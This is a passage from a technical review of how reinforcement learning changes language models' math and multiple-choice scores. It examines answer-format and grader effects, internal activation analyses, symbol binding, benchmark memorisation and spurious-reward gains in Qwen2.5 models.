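| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 83.2% | 82.9% | −0.3 |

The second setup raised the base model's score by 13.5 points and barely changed the other models' scores. Oat-Zero's lead over the base model fell from 27.4 points to 15.1, so more than half of the gain from RL remained.

Temperature may explain most of the change. Xin and colleagues used a temperature of 0 for the scores in the table. In a separate experiment at 0.6, the same base model scored 61.7%, and a model they had trained with RL stayed at about 74%.

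Some reported gains disappeared. The Open-RS models are RL-trained versions of a distilled model with 1.5 billion parameters, and their developers reported improvements of 10 to 15 points on several benchmarks. Hochlehnert and colleagues found no significant improvement. On AIME 2024, the three Open-RS models averaged 28.9% to 31.3% over ten runs, compared with 28.7% for the original. Anyone looking for the mechanism behind the reported gain would have been explaining a difference that probably didn't exist. DeepScaleR, another RL-trained version of the same model, did improve, to 37.0%.

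### Grading the same answers twice

Answer format can create a gap even when both models are tested under identical settings. *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) gives an example from ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. The base model Qwen2.5-7B ended a solution with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s." Its RL-trained version ended with \boxed{B}, a LaTeX command that draws a box around the answer. Both answers were correct, but a grading program that reads only boxed answers credited only the second.

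Lyu measured how much of the apparent gain from RL comes from such cases by grading each response twice. The first grade used an answer extractor copied from public evaluation code. The second used a fixed extractor that also accepts answers stated in ordinary text. The format share is the part of the gain that disappears with the second extractor:

format share = (gain with the public extractor − gain with the fixed extractor) / gain with the public extractor

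On 500 ARC-Challenge questions, the gain was 30.6 points with the box-only extractor and 9.8 points with the fixed extractor. Answer format therefore accounts for 20.8 points, or 68%, of the 30.6-point gain.

The fixed extractor looks for an option letter in six places, in a set order:

1. alone inside a box
2. inside a box as formatted text
3. after "the answer is" or a similar phrase
4. after "Answer:"
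5. alone on a line
6. after "option" or "choice"

It uses the first of these that appears anywhere in the response and takes its last occurrence. If it finds no letter, the answer counts as wrong.

Overall, the format share was 82%, with a 95% interval from 77% to 87%. The average gain was 22.5 points with the public extractors and 4.0 with the fixed one. These figures pool 46 comparisons, each of one pair of models on one benchmark, with one prompt and one public extractor. The comparisons cover four pairs of base and RL-trained models with 7 billion parameters, three multiple-choice benchmarks outside mathematics and two prompts. They use only 20 sets of outputs, because several extractors graded the same responses. Three pairs of Qwen models account for 98.5% of the total gain.

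Lyu included a comparison only if the public extractor showed a clear gain and the fixed extractor could parse at least half of each model's answers, at similar rates for both models. Selecting for large apparent gains may favour comparisons where format has a large effect. Including every comparison with a nonzero gain lowers the share to 75%.

The base models usually stated their answers in text rather than in a box. Among responses that the fixed extractor could read, a box appeared in 27% of the base models' responses and 58% of the RL-trained models'. The format share varied with the prompt, from 79% when it asked for a box to 86% when it did not.

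Lyu wrote the fixed extractor, so its rules could have produced the result. As a check, two language models read 2,720 of the responses without being shown the correct answers or which model had written each response, and a third settled their disagreements. Based on their readings, the format share was 77%. When the fixed extractor found an answer, theirs matched it 98.6% of the time. In about a tenth of all the responses, they found an answer where the extractor found none, and these answers were correct more often for the RL-trained models.

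The share depends heavily on the public extractor. For the ARC-Challenge responses in the example, two extractors each gave a gain of 30.6 points. A third, which also reads letters in the text, gave a gain of 1.0, and a fourth, which looks for a line beginning "Answer:", gave a loss of 1.8. The language models read 80 of each model's responses to these questions and found both models 90% accurate, so even the fixed extractor's 9.8-point figure is probably too high.

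Lyu's 82% is not an estimate of how much published gains are inflated, because Lyu chose the prompts and applied some extractors to benchmarks that the extractors' developers don't use them for. The developers of most of these RL-trained models used an evaluation script that also reads letters in the text. The result may not apply to larger models. Between Qwen2.5-32B and a version of it trained with another RL recipe, format accounted for only 2% of the gap, with an interval from −19% to 20%. The base model already put nearly every answer in a box when asked.

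Regrading needs only the models' responses, so it works for any two models, including closed ones and those without a common ancestor.

### Rewarding format alone

If format accounts for much of the gain from RL, training a model on format alone should reproduce much of that gain. Xin and colleagues tried this on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They rewarded a response with 1 if it had a box containing valid mathematical notation, whether or not the answer was right, and 0 otherwise. The last column of the table is calculated by assuming that only correctly formatted responses could count as right.

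| Training | Right answers on MATH500 | Correct format | Right answers among correctly formatted responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.7% | 87.3% | 70.7% |
| RL with a reward for format | 70.1% | 96.3% | 72.8% |
| RL with a reward for right answers | 74.0% | 95.0% | 77.9% |

The format reward raised the score by 8.4 points, which is 68% of the 12.3 points gained with the ordinary reward. If training had only increased the number of correctly formatted responses, and 70.7% of these were still right, the score would have risen to 68.1%. That accounts for 6.4 of the 8.4 points. The same calculation attributes 5.4 of the ordinary reward's 12.3 points, or 44%, to format. Both estimates are probably too high, because a response without a valid boxed answer may have gone wrong earlier.

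In the first 15 training steps, the two rewards improved accuracy at nearly the same rate, and Xin and colleagues attribute about 85% of the total improvement to this period. After that, the format reward no longer improved accuracy. This reward may have taught the model to stop repeating itself, as well as where to put its answer. Before training, the model often repeated itself, for example by writing one box after another, but this mostly stopped within the same 15 steps.

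Results varied among other models. For a Llama-based model, the format reward produced 83% of the ordinary reward's gain on MATH500. For Mathstral, a mathematics model from Mistral, it added only 0.6 points, compared with 10.4 for the ordinary reward.

Format may also help explain why RL on a single problem can work. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on one problem and raised its MATH500 score from 36.0% to 73.6%, the same score as with 1,209 problems. They attribute a large part of the gain from the full set to fixing the model's format, which may also be the main cause of the gain from some single problems. The 36.0% starting score is also doubtful, because Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 51.7% for the same base model.

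### What changes inside the model

In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) looked for this format change in a model's activations. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics with RL and saved 13 checkpoints over 600 steps. The reward required a correct answer inside either a box or a pair of answer tags.

If each checkpoint had its own SAE, latent number 500 in one would have nothing to do with latent number 500 in the next. Du and colleagues therefore trained a single SAE on activations from all 13 checkpoints, so that each latent stands for the same direction throughout training. For every token, the SAE keeps the 32 most active of its 12,288 latents. The drift of latent f is

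Δ_f = ā_f(final) − ā_f(start)

where ā_f is the latent's average activation over the test prompts. RL amplified a latent if its drift is positive and suppressed it if its drift is negative.

Only about ten latents changed substantially, and the changes were largest near the output. The amplified latents were mostly active on arithmetic operators, paragraph breaks, the start of new steps and LaTeX markers. The suppressed ones were active on connecting phrases and on the objects and units in the problem. About 86% of the total amplification occurred in the first 50 training steps. This fits the rapid early gains that Xin and colleagues found with a format reward, although the two studies used different models.

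Du and colleagues then graded every response in three ways. Strict accuracy counts right answers inside a valid wrapper, lenient accuracy counts right answers with or without one, and the wrapper rate is the share of responses with a valid wrapper, whether or not the answer is right. Strict accuracy is roughly lenient accuracy multiplied by the wrapper rate. The researchers also steered the original model by adding the directions of the amplified latents to its residual stream. Brackets show 95% intervals.

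| Model | Strict accuracy | Lenient accuracy | Wrapper rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 5.0% (2–11%) | 27.5% (20–36%) | 9.2% (5–16%) |
| Before RL, with steering | 19.2% (13–27%) | 33.3% (26–42%) | 60.0% (51–68%) |
| After RL | 17.5% (12–25%) | 30.8% (23–40%) | 53.3% (44–62%) |

The figures are consistent with a test of 120 problems. After RL, the model got 15 more answers right under strict grading but only four more under lenient grading, so most of the improvement under strict grading came from better answer formatting.

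Steering recovered 114% of the strict gain by the usual formula. The abstract says around 80%, but either figure is plausible with so few problems. The researchers also chose the best of four steering strengths, and the strongest one reduced strict accuracy to zero. The lenient scores show that steering mostly made the model present its answers in the required form, although a reader who saw only the strict scores might conclude that it had transferred the mathematical ability gained in RL.

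Longer training did seem to improve the answers themselves. The early plateau came from a learning rate that had shrunk almost to zero. When the researchers continued training for 2,000 steps at a constant rate, lenient accuracy rose from the original model's 30.0% to 40.8% on the same test, and strict accuracy rose from 5.0% to 40.8%. Better answers therefore account for about 30% of the strict gain, and format accounts for the rest.

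The rise in lenient accuracy is uncertain. If this test also had 120 problems, as the percentages suggest, the difference is 13 problems, or about 1.8 standard errors without pairing. Format can also affect lenient grading. If a response has no wrapper, the grader takes its last number, which will be wrong if the model keeps writing after its answer. This caused the grader to miss most of the right answers from one OLMo checkpoint that Mao and colleagues tested.

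In another, simpler test by Du and colleagues, adding worked examples to the prompt raised a base model's GSM8K score from 39.6% to 74.8%, almost equal to the RL-trained model's 76.0%. On MATH-500, which is harder, the examples closed only 36% of the gap, so a much larger share of the gap there seems to need something that examples can't supply.

### Removing format and reasoning latents

To find out whether any latents contribute to the mathematics itself, Du and colleagues put together a set they call R. Its latents met four conditions:

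- They were active in the original model's rare correct solutions.
- They distinguished hard mathematics problems from trivial ones.
- RL amplified them on four mathematics benchmarks.
- They were among the most active late in a solution.

A second set, F, contained seven format latents for comparison. The researchers removed each set from the RL-trained model by subtracting its contribution to the residual stream wherever its latents were active.

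| Test | RL-trained model | Without R |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, lenient | 35.8% | 24.2% |
| MATH-500, lenient | 20.8% | 11.7% |

Removing F changed accuracy by no more than 0.8 points, or about one problem, and removing random sets of the same size as R had almost no effect. Without R, the model still wrote orderly-looking solutions, but it used wrong numbers and made arithmetic mistakes. Its accuracy on general knowledge and logic questions hardly changed. R therefore seems necessary for arithmetic in this model but not for reasoning in general.

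Adding R to the original model raised its score by about 6 points at best, compared with 34 from RL. These latents stayed active throughout a solution in the RL-trained model but faded in the original model as the solution went on. The ability may depend on a computation that keeps the latents active, which a constant addition in the same directions can't replace.

The experiment doesn't fully separate format from reasoning. If F controls format, removing it should lower strict accuracy and the wrapper rate, but the paper doesn't give those figures. F also contains none of the strongly amplified latents that the paper identifies by number, so it may not be the set that changes the format.

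The SAE also does not capture about half of the variation in the activations. In models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, similar format latents grew, but removing latents gave no clear results. Using one SAE for all checkpoints makes sense only when the models share a common ancestor.

### Choosing an option and naming its letter

To answer a multiple-choice question, a model must pick an option and output its letter. Researchers call the second step symbol binding. A model that picks the right option but binds it to the wrong letter gets the same score as one that picks the wrong option.

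In *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) designed a test that requires little except symbol binding. A typical question is "Corn is yellow. What color is corn?", followed by four colours labelled A to D. Every model they tested scored 100% when it could write the colour, so any errors when it had to answer with a letter must come from the multiple-choice format.

Olmo 7B's accuracy on this test's colour questions rose from near chance to nearly 100% between 80,000 and 100,000 training steps, while the model was still doing poorly on harder benchmarks. A checkpoint from before this rise and one from after it could have very different multiple-choice scores even if both stored the same facts.

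To find where a model produces its answer letter, Wiegreffe and colleagues ran it on the same question with the options in two orders, so that the right letter was A in one run and B in the other. They then patched the last token's activation from the second run into the first, one layer at a time, and checked whether the answer changed from A to B.

In the 32-layer, instruction-tuned Olmo 7B, the answer changed at layer 24, mainly because of a single attention head. Later layers made the chosen letter more probable. When the options had unusual labels, such as Q, Z, R and X, the model first gave some probability to A, B, C and D, even though they were not in the prompt. It switched to the right labels only at layer 29. This late switch may explain why some models do worse when the labels change.

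These experiments changed only the last token, so they would miss a choice made at an earlier one. In *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026) looked at earlier tokens in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. Using ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, they trained linear probes to identify the winning option from activations at the line break after the last option and at the words "Answer: (" just before the model writes its letter. The probes worked at both places, but succeeded in earlier layers at the line break.

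Such a probe could be detecting the option's position in the list or its letter. Wong and colleagues therefore shuffled the letters without changing the order of the options, and tested the probes again without retraining them. After the last option, the probes in the middle layers still identified the right position but no longer the right letter. Just before the answer, the late layers showed the opposite pattern. The models therefore seem to select an option first and match it to a letter later.

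Patching supports the second stage more strongly than the first. Wong and colleagues replaced part of the activation in one run with the same part from a run with a different answer, changing only what the winner probe reads. Patching just before the answer strongly moved the output towards the other run's letter. Patching after the last option had almost no effect, even though the probe could read the winner there. The model may store its choice there in a form that this patch misses, or it may not use the copy stored there at all.

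Another experiment gives some causal evidence for the first stage. After each option, a probe can detect a direction that indicates whether that option is correct. Wong and colleagues copied this signal from the correct option in one run to the option with the same letter in another run, where that option was wrong. This restored 75–87% of the original letter's logit advantage in Llama and 38–45% in Qwen. The models therefore seem to rely at least partly on a correctness signal attached to each option.

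### Separating a knowledge gap from a binding gap

These results suggest how to examine a multiple-choice question that model B answers correctly and model A does not. If A lacks the knowledge, it should fail before choosing an option, whereas if it has a binding problem, it should choose the right option but output the wrong letter.

| Test on model A | If it lacks the knowledge | If it has a binding problem |
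|---|---|---|
| Colour questions with lettered options | Right | Often wrong |
| The same benchmark question, answered in words | Wrong | Right |
| Probe for the option's position, after the last option | Does not find the right option | Finds the right option |
| New letters, with the options in the same order | Usually picks the same wrong option | May pick a different option |

The probe should be trained on other questions that A answers correctly, with labels that give the right option's position instead of its letter. A correct reading doesn't prove that A knew the answer from the question, because models can sometimes guess the right option from the choices alone.

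To confirm a binding problem, researchers would need to fix it without giving the model the answer. They could put a few solved colour questions in A's prompt. These show the multiple-choice format but teach nothing about the benchmark's subject, so any questions that A newly gets right were probably binding failures. Patching in B's activation from just before the answer would not work, since that activation may already contain the answer's letter.

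No study has used this full procedure to explain a score gap. Wiegreffe and colleagues used patching only on questions the model had answered correctly, and Wong and colleagues studied only two fairly small models. Many of the models Wiegreffe and colleagues tested were nearly perfect on the colour questions but much weaker on MMLU, so binding failures explain few of their MMLU mistakes. Such failures are more likely to matter for very small models, early checkpoints and tests with unusual labels.

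The tests in the table examine one model at a time, so A and B don't need a common ancestor. Only the probe requires access to a model's activations, so researchers could run the other three tests on a closed model.

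## Can internal analysis tell memorised answers from problem solving?

A model can answer correctly by solving the problem or by recalling the answer from its training data, and the written solution may look the same either way. Researchers have studied this most closely in the Qwen2.5 models, whose mathematics scores rise even when reinforcement learning rewards wrong answers.

### Gains from random and wrong rewards

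Shao and colleagues reported the effect in *Spurious Rewards* in 2025. RL improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500 when the rewards were random, and also when they went to wrong answers. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mirage or Method?*, found the same with the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B but not with a Llama model:

| Reward during RL | Qwen2.5-7B on MATH500 | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
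| No RL | 40.8% | 32.5% |
| For right answers | 71.0% | 38.6% |
| Random | 57.5% | 26.8% |
| For wrong answers | 57.0% | 26.4% |

Random rewards contain no information about the answers, so training with them can only have brought out something Qwen2.5 already had. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) considered two explanations. Qwen2.5 may be so good at mathematics that almost any training brings out its skill, or its pretraining data may have contained MATH500, in which case RL could be making it recall the answers.

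Answer format is a third possible explanation. In tests by Wu and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B scored 40.0% with its chat template, close to the starting score in the table, and 67.6% without it. Removing the template helped the untrained model more than random rewards did. It also raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 50.6% to 72.2%, and Wu and colleagues conclude that this model's apparent gain from RL is largely adaptation to the template. *Mirage or Method?* reports that rewarding format alone raised Qwen2.5-7B to 55.3%, almost as high as random rewards did.

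A format effect does not rule out memory, because the format could raise the score while the model still relies on memorised answers to reach it.

### Completing a question from its first part

To check for memorised questions, Wu and colleagues gave each model the first 60% of a question and had it continue with the most probable token at each step. They counted how often the model reproduced the rest of the question word for word.

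| Benchmark | Questions | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 83 | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0% | 0% |
| MinervaMath | 272 | 0.4% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025 version) | 100 | 0% | 0% |

One MATH500 question asks for how many integers n above 1 the number 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power. Given only the opening words, up to "n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B produced the rest of the question, including 2²⁴, and then the correct answer, 7. Llama produced a different question about divisors. The opening gives no way to infer 2²⁴, so the question was almost certainly in Qwen2.5's training data. The difference between the model's results on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 is also consistent with memorisation, because the 2025 problems appeared after its release.

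A second measure counts correct answers to the truncated questions. Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered 53.6% of the MATH500 questions correctly from their first 60%, compared with 2.4% for Llama-3.1-8B. That comparison exaggerates the difference, because this Llama model answered only 1.6% of the complete questions correctly. The instruction-tuned Llama, a fairer control, scored 43.6% on complete questions and 15.0% on truncated ones, so some answers are easy to guess from part of the question. But Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on truncated questions was about three quarters of its full score, compared with only about a third for the instruction-tuned Llama.

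The test shows that a model remembers the text of a question, but not that it uses a remembered answer when it sees the whole question. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) cites earlier work by Magar and Schwartz in which models memorised test items but this did not change their answers.

The test can also miss contamination when training data contain reworded versions of test questions, which *The Illusion of Reasoning* (2026) calls evasive contamination. This can happen by accident, for example when a model learns from synthetic problems generated by another model. *LogitTrace* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which training on paraphrased MMLU questions inflated Llama 2's score from around 50% to nearly 89%.

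The test needs only a model's text continuations, so it works for models without a common ancestor. Qwen2.5-Math-7B beats the instruction-tuned Llama by 28.6 points on MATH500, which Qwen has partly memorised, but by only about 4 points on each of MinervaMath and LiveMathBench. Memorisation probably contributes to the larger gap, but it is hard to say how much, because both models score below 15% on the other two benchmarks, which leaves less room for a gap.

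### Rewards on newly generated arithmetic

If random rewards work by making Qwen2.5 recall answers, they should not help on problems that did not exist when the model was trained. To test this, Wu and colleagues wrote a program that generates arithmetic expressions from whole numbers up to 100 and their fractions, squares and cubes. Their benchmark, RandomCalculation, has 1,000 problems for each length from 1 to 20 operations.

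The answers are often long decimals, so a reward only for exact matches would almost never be paid. They used a graded reward instead:

r = 1 − 0.5 · min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 · min(|a − b| / (|b| + ε), 1)

Here a is the model's answer, b is the right one, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If the right answer is 200 and the model outputs 201, it loses 0.5 for the absolute error and 0.0025 for the relative error, so the reward is about 0.50.

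Researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 problems with five operations and, separately, on 700 with ten. They tested it on the remaining 300 of each kind. With correct rewards, the model improved steadily, and its average reward passed the original model's best from 16 tries per problem. Random rewards gave small, unstable gains on the five-operation problems, and these gains faded on the ten-operation ones. Reversing the rewards made performance collapse.

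Wu and colleagues conclude that this rules out strong mathematical ability as the explanation. But RandomCalculation's problems are a different kind from MATH500's, as well as being new. Qwen2.5 becomes less accurate as the expressions get longer, so it may be weak at ten-operation arithmetic. A fair test of the ability explanation needs new problems that the model can already solve reasonably often.

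The paper's explanation of why random rewards work supports the same conclusion. GRPO, the RL algorithm it used, limits how far a token's probability can move in one update, typically to between 0.8 and 1.2 times its old value. With random rewards, the only systematic effect left is a push back towards that range. A token with an old probability of 0.5 is pushed up if it falls below 0.4 and down if it rises above 0.6. A token at 0.85 is pushed up if it falls below 0.68, but it is never pushed down, because its upper limit is 1.02 and a probability can't exceed 1. Training therefore strengthens whatever the model already strongly favours. This would happen whether the model's confidence came from memory or from skill.

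*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) gives a related account, in which training with random rewards mainly changes how varied a model's outputs are. The paper also says that none of its training datasets is among the listed sources for Qwen2.5-Math, but the test questions could still have been in the pretraining data.

### Random rewards can help without contamination

*Mirage or Method?* reports gains from random rewards on tasks that showed no sign of memorisation. One is the Operation category of KOR-Bench, a reasoning benchmark designed to depend little on prior knowledge. Neither Qwen2.5-7B nor Llama could exactly complete any of the questions, even when given 80% of the text. The models trained on SynLogic, a collection of synthetic logic puzzles, and the last row gives results on separate puzzles from the same collection.

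| Test | Model | No RL | Random rewards | Wrong answers rewarded | Right answers rewarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KOR-Bench Operation | Qwen2.5-7B | 27.2% | 53.6% | 60.8% | 82.4% |
| KOR-Bench Operation | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 60.4% | 69.2% | 70.0% | 76.0% |
| SynLogic | Qwen2.5-7B | 1.5% | 10.2% | 0.0% | 42.6% |

The Operation scores are consistent with a 250-question set, which would make Qwen's 26.4-point gain from random rewards about six standard errors. A format reward produced a 10-point gain, so format may account for some of the gain from random rewards. The paper argues that such rewards help when the base model can already solve a task within a few tries. The SynLogic result fits this argument less well, because Qwen2.5-7B could solve hardly any of the puzzles at first but still improved.

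These results show that random rewards can raise a score without contamination, but contamination may still have played a part on MATH500. The standard errors also understate the uncertainty, because random-reward runs can end at very different scores, as Mao and colleagues found with OLMo. On some other clean tasks, random rewards lowered scores. For example, Qwen2.5-7B fell from 45.2% to 32.7% on BBH, a set of multi-step reasoning tasks.

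### A proposed memory circuit

Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked inside the network for recalled answers. They compared the 28-layer Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a copy that Shao and colleagues had trained with spurious rewards. They treated MATH500 and MinervaMath as contaminated and LiveMathBench as clean.

Their first clue was perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a model. For an answer of T tokens it is

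perplexity = exp(−(1/T) Σ log P(yₜ | question, earlier answer tokens))

Perplexity is lower when a model gives the tokens in a text higher probability. When Qwen was trained for 150 steps with wrong answers rewarded, its perplexity on the correct MATH500 answers fell, but its perplexity on the questions and answers together rose. Yan and colleagues call this the Perplexity Paradox and interpret it as a shift from general language modelling to recall. In Llama and OLMo, both perplexities rose. On LiveMathBench, Qwen's perplexity stayed high.

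The rise in overall perplexity is weak evidence for recall, since it also occurred in the two models that showed no sign of memorisation. The fall in answer perplexity is more informative, because the model assigns the right answer a higher probability straight after the question, without a written solution. But learning the usual form of an answer would also lower answer perplexity.

To locate the change, the researchers copied activations from the RL-trained model into the base model, one layer at a time, and measured how much of the accuracy gain this recovered. Elsewhere the paper describes swapping activations between memorised and other questions, so the exact procedure is unclear. Copying MLP activations recovered far more of the gain than copying attention head activations. Recovery was high from the early layers through layer 20 and dropped sharply at layer 21.

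Yan and colleagues combined this with other measurements to propose a circuit with two parts. Layers 18–20, the "Functional Anchor", trigger the recall of a stored answer. The layers from 21 onwards, the "Structural Adapters", reshape the residual stream to make use of it. The other measurements were:

- **Replacing weights.** They replaced the weights of one MLP part at a time with averaged or random values and measured how much the model's predictions changed. For two of the three parts, the effect peaked at layers 21–22.
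- **The logit lens.** This method converts the residual stream at an intermediate layer directly into token probabilities, as if it were the last layer. In one question with the answer 4, a first signal appeared at layer 19, and the MLP at layer 23 then strongly promoted "4".
- **Separation of two groups.** They compared questions that the model had newly learned to answer with questions it had always answered correctly. Activations for the two groups diverged fastest at layers 18–20, and a linear probe told them apart best at layer 20.

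None of these methods identifies recall on its own. Patching recovered the gain from many early layers, so it gives little reason to single out layers 18–20. Replacing a layer's weights with averages shows that the layer matters to the output, but not that RL changed it. To test whether RL changed it, the comparison should use the base model's weights. The probe could be detecting difficulty rather than recall, because the base model got the questions in one group wrong and those in the other right.

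The logit-lens example is also ambiguous. The problem was to rewrite −4 < 2(x − 1) < 8 as a < x < b and give a + b. In the successful run, the model derived −1 < x < 5 and added the two ends before stating its final answer, so a strong signal for "4" at the final answer could come from the written working. In a failed run, the model made a mistake and answered 3, yet its late MLPs still promoted "4". That fits a stored answer better, though the model could also have computed the correct sum internally.

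Llama and OLMo are limited as controls. Patching recovered almost nothing in them, but spurious rewards had barely improved either model, so there was little gain to recover. Qwen3-8B is a more useful control because it showed signs of contamination and spurious rewards improved it greatly. Its logit-lens pattern resembled that of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but its patching results resembled those of Llama and OLMo. Yan and colleagues attribute this to weaker contamination. It could also mean that large gains from spurious rewards do not require the proposed circuit.

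### Resetting the layers

In the most direct test, Yan and colleagues restored the base model's MLP weights in some layers of the RL-trained model. They also tested the reverse, keeping the RL-trained weights only in the proposed circuit. The table gives accuracy on the questions they call leaked.

| Version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Leaked MATH500 questions | Leaked MinervaMath questions |
|---|---|---|
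| Base model | 78% | 50% |
| RL-trained model | 98% | 88% |
| RL-trained, layers 18–20 reset | 86% | 72% |
| RL-trained, layers 21–22 reset | 92% | 78% |
| Base, with RL-trained layers 21–22 | 80% | 32% |
| Base, with RL-trained layers 18–20 | not stated | 42% |
| Base, with RL-trained layers 18–22 | not stated | 46% |

Layers 18–20 contribute to the gain. Resetting them removed 12 of the 20 points gained on MATH500 (60%) and 16 of the 38 gained on MinervaMath (42%), but hardly affected questions the model had always solved.

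The evidence that layers 18–20 contribute more than their neighbours is thin. The first reset covered three layers and the second covered two, and the losses per layer were similar, at 4 and 3 points on MATH500 and about 5 points for each reset on MinervaMath. The percentages are consistent with only 50 questions per subset, in which case the two resets differ by three questions on MATH500. Resetting three layers elsewhere in the network would be a useful control, but the paper describes none for this model. Random weights in any three layers would probably do serious damage, so the reported fall to 34% accuracy when layers 18–20 had random weights is little evidence that those layers matter more.

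The reverse test failed. With all five RL-trained layers, the base model scored 46% on the leaked MinervaMath questions, below its original 50%. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that neither group of layers is sufficient alone, and they take the result as evidence that the two work together. But the two groups together transferred none of the gain, so much of what RL changed must lie in other layers.

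### What "leaked" means

This whole account depends on which questions count as memorised. Yan and colleagues called a question leaked if the model got it wrong before RL and right afterwards, and stable if it got it right both times. They did not identify leaked questions by searching for them in the training data.

A model's answer to a question can go from wrong to right for other reasons, including a better answer format, a real improvement in skill or a lucky sample. Format alone could produce a group about as large as the full leaked group in the study by Yan and colleagues, which has 128 questions. When Wu and colleagues removed the chat template, the number of MATH500 questions that Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered correctly rose from 253 to 361, so at least 108 questions went from wrong to right without any further training.

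The base model's 78% score on leaked MATH500 questions makes this a practical concern. These questions are defined as ones the base model got wrong, so it should have scored zero. The paper treats the 78% as a sign of existing contamination but does not explain how it fits the definition. The researchers may have selected the questions and run the reset tests under different conditions, such as with a different prompt or several samples. Whatever the reason, the base model could already answer most of the questions on which the circuit is meant to explain the improvement.

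A smaller model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, has the opposite mismatch. The trained version should answer all 38 leaked questions correctly, but it answered only 15 (39.5%). Resetting layers 18–20 reduced that to one (2.6%). The effect is large, but the unstable labels make it hard to interpret.

The two other benchmarks add to the doubt. LiveMathBench is supposed to be clean, yet the same rule produces a "leaked" group there too. Accuracy on that group stayed at 70% in every reset test, which supports the memory account. But questions the model had always solved were more sensitive to the resets, the reverse of the pattern on MATH500. Yan and colleagues attribute this to other differences between the two groups, and such differences could equally affect the MATH500 results.

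MinervaMath may not be contaminated. Given the first 60% of each question, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed only one of the 272, and He and colleagues use it as a clean benchmark. However, Yan and colleagues report that completions of its newly solved questions improved after RL. If the benchmark is nevertheless clean, resetting layers 18–20 reduced a gain that did not come from memory, so those layers cannot be specific to recall.

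An independent label for memorised questions would make the test much stronger. Researchers could check which of the newly solved questions the base model can complete when given only the first part, then compare these with questions of similar difficulty that it can't complete. If the resets lowered accuracy only on the questions it can complete, the layers would be much more likely to be involved in recall.

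### Scaling individual neurons

Yan and colleagues also changed single neurons while the model generated its answer. They ranked the neurons in each layer by

sᵢ = |kᵢ| · (1 + λ · oᵢ)

where kᵢ is the neuron's activation, oᵢ is the share of the correct answer's tokens among the ten tokens the neuron promotes most, and λ sets how much that share counts. They then multiplied the activations of the top ten neurons by a fixed factor. At layer 18, weakening them lowered accuracy on the contaminated benchmarks by 3.8 points and strengthening them raised it by 4.4. On the clean benchmark there was no consistent pattern.

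The ranking uses the correct answer, so strengthening neurons that promote that answer could raise accuracy whether the model had remembered it or computed it. The paper's appendix gives results for every layer and several factors, with accuracy ranging from 32.5% to 57.5% across the whole network. Those scores move in steps of 2.5 points, which suggests about 40 questions and a standard error of nearly 8 points, too large for the test to detect a 4-point effect.

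One example does look like recall, because the model's answer was right but contradicted its own working. A MATH500 question asks for the sum of an infinite series of Fibonacci fractions, which is 2. With the neurons strengthened, the model listed partial sums that had already reached 2.519 and were still rising, then concluded that they approached 2.

### The probe-gated audit

Weakening the neurons on every question could damage ordinary reasoning, so the researchers weaken them only when a question shows strong signs of leakage. A probe at layer 19 scores each question for these signs. If the score is higher than that of 99% of control prompts, the program halves the activations of 50 neurons in that layer. A correct answer that disappears under this treatment presumably depended on the memory circuit.

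| Questions | Treatment applied | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500, newly solved after RL | 79 of 128 | 100% | 85.2% |
| AIME 2025 | 0 of 30 | 30% | 30% |
| LiveMathBench | 0 of 100 | 21% | 21% |
| OlymMATH (easy, English) | 0 of 100 | 7% | 7% |
| OmniMATH | 3 of 100 | 36% | 35% |

The treatment removed 19 of the 128 newly correct answers, worth 3.8 points of the MATH500 score. By this test, about 15% of the new successes depended on the circuit. The other 109 remained correct, including 60 of the 79 that the probe had flagged. Some of these may come from memory, since halving 50 neurons in one layer may not be enough to stop recall. But the audit gives no evidence of that, and better formatting, skill or chance could explain them equally well.

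Even the 15% may be too high. All 128 answers were correct at the start, so no disturbance could raise the score. The paper reports a p-value of about 0.000004 for the drop, but that only rules out an equal chance of gains and losses, which was already impossible. To show that these neurons matter, the researchers would need to halve 50 other neurons on the same questions and find fewer losses.

The program almost never applied the treatment on the newer benchmarks, so their scores could hardly change. The unchanged scores therefore don't show that the treatment leaves real reasoning intact. Applying it to LiveMathBench regardless of the probe's score would test this.

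### Other internal detectors

He and colleagues tried to detect contamination with LogitTrace, a method based on how early a model settles on its answer. It applies the logit lens at the start of the answer and records, at each layer, the probability of each digit from 0 to 9 and how concentrated these probabilities are. A small neural network then classifies the record as contaminated or clean. The models tended to settle on a digit in earlier layers when the question was contaminated.

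The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, alongside those of a simpler detector that uses only the perplexity of the text. Each cell gives the share of contaminated questions that the method caught, followed by the share of clean questions that it wrongly flagged.

| Version of the questions | LogitTrace | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 89.4% / 5.6% | 96.1% / 3.8% |
| Rephrased | 56.2% / 2.6% | 38.4% / 3.7% |
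| Translated into French | 64.2% / 9.4% | 30.9% / 3.0% |
| Slightly altered | 51.7% / 1.9% | 26.7% / 3.0% |

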